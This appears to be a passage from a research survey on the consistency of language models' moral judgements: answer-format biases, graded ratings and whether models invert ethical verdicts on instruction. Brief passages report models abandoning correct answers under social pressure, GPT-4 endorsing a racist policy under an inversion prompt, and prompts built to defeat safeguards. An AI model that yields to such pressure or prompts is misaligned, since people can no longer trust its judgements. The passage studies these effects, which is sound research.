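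This still doesn't separate a preference for the word "yes" from a tendency to affirm whatever is asked. Huang therefore replaced the words with letters, using "A" for yes and "B" for no in some prompts and the reverse in others. Combined with the two verbs and two printed orders, this gives eight versions of each question. Averaging over them in different ways shows how much a model favours a letter, how much it favours a position, and how much it still tends to answer yes regardless of which letter means yes. The letters need balancing because labels can also affect answers. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that models' moral choices were highly sensitive to changes as small as replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)".

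### Two models with opposite problems

The table shows two of the models with reasoning turned off. The apparent bias is measured with the options in the usual order, "yes or no", and equals the word pull plus the position pull.

| Model | Apparent bias | Word pull | Position pull | Verdict pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | −0.08 | −0.03 | about −0.05 | +0.42 |

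A bias of −0.91 means that Sonnet 4.5's two shares of "yes" answers added up to 0.09 on average. It answered "no" almost every time, whether the question was about approving or opposing.

Such answers are not necessarily incoherent, since someone with no view could honestly say "no" both to approving and to opposing. But neutrality is a poor explanation here, because that person would also choose the letter for "no" both times, producing a strong negative verdict pull, and Sonnet 4.5's was close to zero. The word itself seems to matter most. The exact figures are uncertain because Huang's automatic decoder could not read about a fifth of this model's yes-no answers, and fewer than half of the planned sets of matching questions were complete.

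Luna's yes-no answers look nearly unbiased. When the answers were labelled with letters, it tended to affirm both a question and its reverse. A pull of +0.42 corresponds to affirming about 71% of the time on average. Huang found the same tendency with other pairs of labels, at strengths from +0.16 to +0.42, and concludes that Luna would pass an ordinary test with reversed questions, and that the test would miss its largest bias.

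The conclusion may be too strong. If Luna's verdict pull were equally large in yes-no questions, a pull of about −0.45 against the word "yes" would have to cancel it. Alternatively, the verdict pull may arise mainly when the model has to translate its answer into a letter. In a further experiment in the study's supplement, Huang reversed the whole question instead of swapping "approve" for "oppose", and Luna's verdict pull shrank to between +0.07 and +0.13, too small to distinguish from zero. The +0.42 has therefore been shown only for the word swap.

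Every configuration had at least one kind of pull that was statistically distinguishable from zero, and 20 of the 23 still did after a strict correction for multiple comparisons. Reasoning before answering reduced the largest pulls. Sonnet 4.5's apparent bias moved 0.70 towards zero when the model had a reasoning budget. Luna's verdict pull fell from +0.42 to +0.22 at a high reasoning setting, but its apparent bias stayed at about −0.08, so a researcher who measured only apparent bias would have missed the improvement. In Elkins and Chun's audit, the reasoning version of Grok 4.1 likewise had a lower index than the non-reasoning version (0.23 against 0.48).

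### Ratings and free-text decisions

If a yes-no answer depends so much on its form, the model may have no steady judgement on the question. Huang tested this by asking each model to rate how acceptable it was to break the rule and, separately, how acceptable the alternative was. The questions came in 24 versions, which varied the scale, its direction and the wording. The graded stance is the average rating for breaking the rule minus the average rating for the alternative, with both put on a scale from 0 to 1. For example, average ratings of 0.7 for breaking the rule and 0.4 for keeping it give a stance of +0.3.

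The graded stance was much steadier than the yes-no answers. On a scale from −1 to +1, its typical spread across equivalent versions was 0.10 to 0.21, depending on the configuration. Sonnet 4.5 strongly rejected breaking the rule in the Robin Hood dilemma, with a stance of −0.95 and a spread of 0.08. The same model, with the same reasoning setting, answered "no" to nearly every yes-no question.

Sonnet 4.5 had no clear stance on other dilemmas. On one called Rope Ladder, its stance was −0.02 with a spread of 0.10, so small changes in wording could move it to either side of zero. On at least six of the 18 dilemmas, the spread was larger than the stance's distance from zero.

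Huang also removed the answer options and asked models to state in their own words what they would do. Two other language models then classified each reply as choosing the rule-breaking course, the alternative or neither clearly. Both classed 97.5% of 23,035 replies as commitments, and they never assigned opposite decisions to the same reply. Whether a reply made a commitment at all was harder to judge. On a set of deliberately difficult replies, Huang's own labels matched one classifier's on this question 88% of the time and the other's 78%. Elkins and Chun had found a similar weakness in automatic classifiers, which labelled hedged replies as firm positions.

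Huang compared the free-text decisions with the graded stances across the dilemmas for each configuration and found a median correlation of 0.87. The stance calculated from balanced binary questions, which cancel out bias toward particular words or positions, matched the free-text decisions equally well. So the binary answers contain information about the model's stance, but a single question may not reveal it.

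A correlation of 0.87 means that a model usually chose to break the rule in the dilemmas where it rated rule-breaking as more acceptable. It doesn't mean that the methods gave the same verdict 87% of the time. If one method had been more favourable to rule-breaking by the same amount in every dilemma, the correlation would not have changed.

An unusual judgement also stayed the same across formats. Gemini 3 Flash rated the sacrificial option in a dilemma about Rwanda at +0.99, while the models' average was −0.67. Huang checked whether it had misread the scale. It rated the sacrifice as acceptable whether high or low numbers meant acceptable, and it supported the sacrifice in its written reasons and free-text decisions.

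Ratings can also be misleading if researchers reverse the questions carelessly. In *MAEBE*, Erisken, Gothard and colleagues (2025) asked models to rate 90 moral statements from 1 to 7, and reversed both the statements and the scale, so a model with a steady view should give the same number both times. For most of the six models, scores on statements about harming some people for a greater good shifted a great deal, sometimes from one side of neutral to the other, although the models' written reasons seemed to follow the reversed logic. Erisken and colleagues suggest that post-training against harm makes models react mainly to the first harm a statement mentions.

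But one of their own pairs shows that a shift need not be a contradiction. The original statement is that people in a survival scenario have a moral duty to share food equally with a stranger, and the reversed one is that they have a moral duty to put their own supply first. Someone who thinks neither is a duty would disagree with both. Their "disagree" would be 2 on the original scale and 6 on the reversed one, so they would appear to change sides despite being consistent. The reversed prompt also still described 1 as the lowest rating and 7 as the highest, even though 1 now meant "strongly agree", which may have confused the models.

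### Which ethical answers are steady enough to invert?

The pull of a word or position matters most when a model is nearly undecided. Huang describes this with a formula for the probability of endorsing the action:

probability = σ((θ ± m)/s)

Here θ is the graded stance, m is the push from the form of the question, and s sets how gradually the model's answers change as its stance changes. The push is added for one question of a flip pair and subtracted for the other. The function σ converts any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%.

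Suppose m and s are both 0.2. An undecided model (θ = 0) endorses the action 73% of the time on one question and 27% on the other. For a model that strongly favours the action (θ = 0.8), the figures are 99% and 95%. The push is equally strong in both cases, but it changes the model's usual answer only when the model is undecided.

A model can therefore look steady because it clearly favours one answer on most of a test's questions. Gemini 3 Flash had the lowest index in Elkins and Chun's audit (0.00, but 0.18 in the companion study), and its total bias in Huang's study was close to zero. According to the fitted formula, it was near a tie on only three of the 18 dilemmas and had two substantial pulls in opposite directions. More evenly balanced dilemmas might have exposed those pulls.

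van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern in 2,939 everyday dilemmas from Reddit. Four models assigned blame to the narrator, the other party, both or neither. Small edits changed 7.5% of verdicts, roughly what the models' ordinary variation between repeated runs would produce. Retelling the same conflict from a different point of view changed 24.3%. Dilemmas on which a model's repeated answers varied were also the ones on which its verdict changed most easily.

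The task format mattered even more. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva asked for the explanation before the verdict in one format and moved the instructions to another part of the prompt in another. The verdicts under these two formats matched in only 67.6% of cases, though neither change was a request for a different answer. An instruction to invert usually changes the prompt at least as much, so some ethical answers would probably flip even if the model ignored the instruction's meaning.

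The best dilemmas for testing inversion are therefore those where a model's ratings are far from neutral and its answers to both versions of the question agree. Using only these would exclude most contested cases, which makes the test more reliable but limits it to the ethical questions that most resemble factual ones.

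## Do models invert ethical judgements when told to?

Even a consistent ethical judgement can have more than one opposite. Suppose someone finds a lost wallet with the owner's address in it and keeps the cash. A model that normally judges this wrong could invert its answer by saying that keeping the cash is not wrong, that it is good, or that the finder has a duty to keep it. Only the first is a plain negation; the other two are stronger claims, because many acts that are not wrong are neither good nor a duty.

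Wearing a blue shirt is one such act. The table shows what happens when a model inverts two answers about each act.

| Question | Keeping the cash | Wearing a blue shirt |
|---|---|---|
| Is it wrong? | Yes → No | No → Yes |
| Is it a duty? | No → Yes | No → Yes |

The inverted answers about the cash are consistent with each other, but those about the shirt imply that people both must and must not wear it. A model can therefore invert every answer correctly without adopting a coherent immoral outlook.

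The opposite of a piece of advice can also be a competing course of action. Erisken and colleagues took the statement that it is morally correct to inflict extreme pain in an experiment guaranteed to produce a painkiller for millions, and inverted it to the statement that the correct choice is to let the millions suffer. Someone with no firm view could reject both statements.

The wording of the instruction also matters. The next table shows how a model that thinks stealing is wrong but eating meat is not would answer if it followed each of three instructions.

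| Question | "Give the wrong answer" | "Give the opposite of your view" | "Answer as an immoral person" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it wrong to keep the cash? | No | No | Probably no |
| Is it wrong for someone to rob you? | No | No | Probably yes |
| Is it wrong to eat meat? | Unclear | Yes | Unclear |

Telling a model to give the wrong answer assumes that there is an agreed right one, and there isn't one for whether eating meat is wrong. Telling it to play an immoral person doesn't require it to reverse every judgement, since an immoral person may still object to being robbed. Role-playing is also a separate skill. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) found that models played characters steadily worse as the characters became less moral, with the largest drop between flawed but good characters and egoists. A model that plays villains badly may still be able to change "wrong" to "not wrong".

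### How to score a refusal

A model may also refuse to answer. This rarely happens with true-false questions, since a false answer about Tokyo harms nobody, but calling cruelty acceptable is closer to what post-training discourages. When Gilg and colleagues gave Gemma 3 27B an evil persona and asked what makes a meaningful life, it declined to play a sadist and recommended empathy, learning and contributing to something larger.

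Researchers should count refusals separately because a refusal neither inverts nor repeats the straight answer. The table gives made-up results for 100 questions that a model answers under a straight instruction.

| Straight answer | Inverted | Repeated | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Wrong" (50 questions) | 22 | 3 | 25 |
| "Not wrong" (50 questions) | 38 | 7 | 5 |
| Total | 60 | 10 | 30 |

The model inverted its answers to 60% of the questions, or 86% of those it answered. If it had answered the other 30 questions, the item-level flip rate could have been anywhere from 60% to 90%.

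This model's refusals also suggest that it still distinguishes what it considers wrong from what it considers acceptable when told to invert its answers. It declined half of the requests to approve of something it considers wrong, but only a tenth of the requests to condemn something it considers acceptable. It might just be reacting to violent words, which researchers could check by using acceptable acts that involve violence, such as self-defence. Replies that give the inverted answer and then add a disclaimer should count as inverted, but the disclaimer should be noted because it is fairly direct evidence that the model has kept its judgement.

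### The ethics probe on opposite day

The most direct evidence comes from Lampinen and colleagues, who trained an ethics probe on questions with no earlier conversation. In Gemma 3 27B, the probe's output reversed under an opposite-day prompt, as their factual probe's had. Both inverted examples in the prompt were factual, so the reversal extended to ethics without an ethical example to copy.

Gemma answered more than 97% of the ethics questions as expected under normal conditions, which suggests that few of them were contested. Qwen3 14B answered 73–78% as expected, depending on the group of questions, so by the earlier formula it answered only 46–56% without guessing. Its ethics probe reversed less cleanly, perhaps because it had fewer settled answers for the instruction to reverse.

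The published accuracy table has no row for ethics, so it is unclear whether Gemma inverted its ethical answers as reliably as its answers about general facts, or only about as often as its answers about consciousness. A reversed probe doesn't show which, because its readings come from answers the researchers supplied.

The probe's reversal also doesn't show that Gemma's ethical judgements changed. The probe was trained only on straight examples, so it is open to the problem that Jayabahu calls perfect aliasing. Lampinen and colleagues reported a mixed probe only for factual questions, so it is unknown whether a mixed probe for ethics would keep following the original verdicts. They had apparently already recorded the kind of data needed to find out.

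### Morality or goodness in general?

Even a probe that still worked under the instruction might be detecting whether something is good in any sense, rather than whether it is moral. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) tested whether models distinguish different kinds of goodness. They wrote 17 sentences about actions ranging from very immoral to very moral, and made four versions of each with different numbers of grammatical errors. People's ratings of the 68 sentences for morality and grammar were almost uncorrelated (0.05). For Gemma 3 27B, the model in the opposite-day experiment, the correlation was 0.40.

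Morality affected the models' grammar ratings more than grammar affected their moral ratings. Gemma's moral ratings matched people's almost perfectly (0.98) and had almost nothing to do with grammar (0.02), but its grammar ratings depended partly on morality. Qwen2.5-7B showed a similar pattern. On a scale from −10 to +10, it rated the grammar of a correct sentence about abandoning one's children at −3.77 and that of a correct sentence about paying for clean water at 9.29. Ratings of what objects were worth also depended on whether the sentence described a good or bad act, even in some closed models that did not confuse morality with grammar.

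Cho and colleagues found that the directions for different kinds of value were close together in the activations of almost all the models they examined. When they reversed the moral component of the activations, ratings of grammar and price became more accurate. An ethics probe could therefore give sensible results on moral questions while also responding to other kinds of goodness. If the probe's output reverses when a model is told to invert its answers, the change may not be specific to morality.

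In *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, Lu, Song and Wang (2025) found an even broader overlap in Qwen2.5-14B. They asked the model to support or oppose 175 value statements, such as one about legal abortion, and identified the main direction along which its activations varied. Positions along this direction correlated at 0.995 with positions along a direction for the truth of simple statements about alphabetical order, and also closely matched those along a direction for positive and negative words. They concluded that the model represents "good" and "true" along a shared axis.

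The axis may instead mainly represent agreement. A model gives a positive answer both when it supports a policy and when it accepts a fact, and an instruction to invert its answers changes the required answer in both cases. This would explain why Lampinen and colleagues' factual and ethical probes reversed together, even if the model's view of facts and ethics did not change. Lu and colleagues did not test inverted instructions, so this explanation remains a guess.

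Evidence from attention heads also suggests that moral and non-moral judgements share machinery. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, studied 14 models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. In each model, they found ten heads that strongly affect whether it completes a phrase with a word like "justified" or "wrong". They compared moral phrases with phrases about prudence, manners, taste and evidence. When the prompt contained the word "morally", the heads accounted for the same share of the effect on both kinds of phrase. Without the word, their share for moral phrases was about 10% lower.

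Liga and colleagues did find something specific to morality. When asked what kind of standard a phrase involved, the models gave the annotators' category the highest probability 81–92% of the time. In seven of eight models, removing or replacing a direction associated with moral words weakened moral verdicts by 2–11%, and other verdicts by less or not at all. Models therefore seem to classify theft as a moral matter but judge it largely through a general mechanism.

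### Evil characters and opposing arguments

Gilg and colleagues' main experiment is related to inversion, but it tests a character's preferences rather than its ethical judgements. They asked Gemma to choose between pairs of tasks, calculated how strongly it preferred each task, and trained a probe to predict those preferences. They then had Gemma choose again while playing Damien Kross, a character who enjoys suffering and wants to help with sabotage.

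The correlation between Kross's preferences and the assistant's was −0.15, whereas an exact reversal would have given −1. A cruel character has no particular reason to reverse the assistant's choice between two harmless mathematics problems, so this persona is a poor substitute for an instruction to invert answers.

The probe's readings reversed on harmful content. Replies that fulfilled harmful requests scored 4.52 points lower than replies to harmless versions of the same requests when Gemma was the assistant, but 1.15 points higher when Gemma was Kross. The comparison probe that had reversed under "you must lie" did not reverse here, so the wording alone probably doesn't explain the change. In the much larger Qwen-3.5-122B, the gap narrowed but did not reverse.

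None of this shows that Gemma came to judge cruelty acceptable. The prompt describes Kross as someone who knows that he has no redeeming qualities, so he could agree that cruelty is wrong and enjoy it anyway. The preference probe would not detect such a conflict between his preferences and his moral judgements.

Another related test is to have a model argue both sides of a dispute. *VAL-Bench* (Gupta, O'Shea and Barez, 2025) uses about 115,000 pairs of prompts drawn from Wikipedia's sections on controversies. One prompt might ask the model to explain why it believes sweatshops harm workers, and the other why it believes they help poor countries develop. A second model scores how far the two replies agree, from 0 for complete contradiction to 100 for complete agreement. A pair scores 50 if the tested model refuses one prompt and 100 if it refuses both.

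That rule makes sense for measuring consistency but would be wrong for measuring inversion, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. The last column below excludes refusals, calculated from the published percentages.

| Model | Consistency score | Refused one side | Refused both sides | Score without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 69 | 30.4% | 15.1% | 71 |
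| Claude Sonnet 4 | 68 | 8.7% | 2.4% | 69 |
| Qwen3-235B, non-reasoning | 43 | 2.4% | 0.3% | 43 |
| GPT-5 chat | 19 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 19 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, before post-training | 7 | 0.3% | 0.0% | 7 |

Gupta and colleagues attribute much of the variation between models to refusals, but removing the refusals barely changes the scores. Replies citing a lack of information may matter more. They made up 18% of Haiku's replies and 24% of Sonnet's, and were much rarer in GPT-5 chat.

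GPT-5 chat usually argued for whichever side the prompt named. It may have had no stable view, or it may have treated the request as an exercise in persuasion. A low score therefore suggests that a model would follow an instruction to invert its ethical judgements, but not that it lacks them.

### Tests with the ETHICS questions

The most suitable existing questions for a direct test come from ETHICS, a benchmark that covers justice, duties, virtues, utilitarianism and commonsense morality. In *Decomposed Trust* and similar studies, the commonsense questions have two opposite answers, "wrong" and "not wrong". No published study appears to have simply told a model to give the opposite answer to these questions and compared each response with the model's normal answer.

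Mindplex's *Evil LLM* (2023), an informal demonstration, told GPT-4 to treat ethical things as unethical and the reverse, and gave it two examples. GPT-4 then approved of a racist sentencing policy and objected to saving a child's life at the expense of a cat's. But the questions were about what a normal American would find reasonable, so GPT-4 was misreporting other people's views as well as reversing moral ones. It also defended the racist policy as promoting "fairness and equality", which shows that it reversed its verdict but still used those words in their usual positive sense.

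*DecodingTrust* (2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 more systematically, using standard moral questions and prompts designed to defeat the models' safeguards. Its robustness tests focused on whether the models still recognised immoral actions. Unless such a test also includes acceptable actions, it can't distinguish a model that inverts its judgements from one that is biased towards answering "not wrong". *Decomposed Trust* (2025) used short commonsense questions from ETHICS under ordinary and adversarial conditions, but an adversarial prompt doesn't necessarily ask for the opposite verdict.

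In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, Kim and Flanigan (2026) used ETHICS to study social pressure, which is related to inversion but different from it. They told nine models that experts or most people favoured one of two answers. On factual questions, when the pressure favoured the right answer, models corrected wrong answers 40% of the time. When it favoured the wrong answer, they abandoned right answers 32% of the time. On moral questions, both figures were 37%. Kim and Flanigan concluded that models can't tell good moral pressure from bad.

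Kim and Flanigan's baseline casts doubt on this. Without any pressure, all nine models scored between 47.9% and 53.4% on the moral questions, where chance was 50%. GPT-4o scored 48.6%, although *An Evaluation of GPT-4 on the ETHICS Dataset* (Rodionov, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2023) had found that GPT-4 performed much better on ETHICS than earlier models. One possible reason is an error in converting the questions to a two-option format. If the answer key no longer matched the questions, pressure towards the key's answers and pressure away from them would have the same average effect, as Kim and Flanigan found. Whatever the cause, the key can't be used to measure inversion when the models' original answers match it about as often as guesses would.

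### Does a model keep its ethical judgements as it keeps facts?

Several results suggest that moral verdicts depend on lasting features of the trained model, and an instruction in a prompt does not change that training. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) found that directions for different areas of morality appear during pre-training and that post-training modifies them. Intervening on these directions changed the models' moral behaviour. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) also found separate directions for the verdict and the style of moral reasoning in three models. Liga and colleagues found that removing ten selected attention heads eliminated 37–39% of the difference between acceptable and unacceptable scenarios in ETHICS, compared with 1–3% for ten random heads.

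The case against models keeping their ethical judgements is that their moral answers often change under influences that provide no new evidence. Even when models were highly confident, Kim and Flanigan's misleading pressure changed 41% of moral answers, compared with 19% of factual ones. However, the factual answers were all correct, while some of the moral ones may not have been, because the answer key is doubtful. *Who Flips?* (2026) reports that models faced with plausible but wrong counter-arguments changed their answers more readily on moral disputes than on mathematics. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that positive emotional context made models more approving and negative context made them less so, reversing up to 20% of yes-or-no verdicts. The effect was smaller in more capable models.

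Models probably keep clear moral judgements, such as that robbery is wrong, when they invert their answers. These judgements come from training, and the instruction to invert gives no reason to revise them. The evidence on contested questions is inconclusive. A model may work out a new verdict each time, and the instruction may affect that process from the start.

A decisive experiment would use factual questions and short moral scenarios with the answers "wrong" and "not wrong". Half of the scenarios would describe acceptable acts. The experiment would ask each question, factual or moral, several times under a straight instruction. The straight and inverted instructions would match in length and emotional tone, and balanced wording and labels would cancel the kind of response bias described earlier.

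Compliance can then be estimated without an answer key. Let S be the share of cases in which two straight answers to the same question agree. Suppose the model reaches its verdict afresh each time and inverts it with probability c. If it inverts, the new answer is the opposite of an earlier straight answer whenever the two underlying verdicts agree. If it doesn't invert, the answers are opposites only when the verdicts disagree. The flip rate, F, is therefore

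F = cS + (1 − c)(1 − S)

which rearranges to

c = (F + S − 1)/(2S − 1)

Suppose a model's straight answers agree 98% of the time on facts and 90% on ethics, and its flip rates are 88.4% and 82%. The compliance rate is 90% in both cases, so the flip rate on ethics is lower only because the model's ethical judgements are less steady. The formula is unreliable when S is close to 0.5, the even split discussed earlier.

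The researchers would also train a mixed probe, as in the factual test proposed earlier, but with the model's usual straight verdict as the label. The test would include sentences that pair bad acts with correct grammar or expensive objects, as Cho and colleagues' do, to rule out the possibility that the probe detects general goodness. It would also need questions on which the model's own steady verdict differs from its prediction of what most people would say, to rule out the possibility that the probe detects popular opinion.

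Finally, they would repeat the earlier push test, moving the activations for an acceptable act towards "wrong" and checking whether the straight and inverted answers change in opposite directions. Repeating the test with factual questions would show whether ethical and factual judgements respond alike. If ethical judgements responded like factual ones only in scenarios where the model's straight answers are steady, the important division would be between settled and unsettled questions rather than between facts and ethics.
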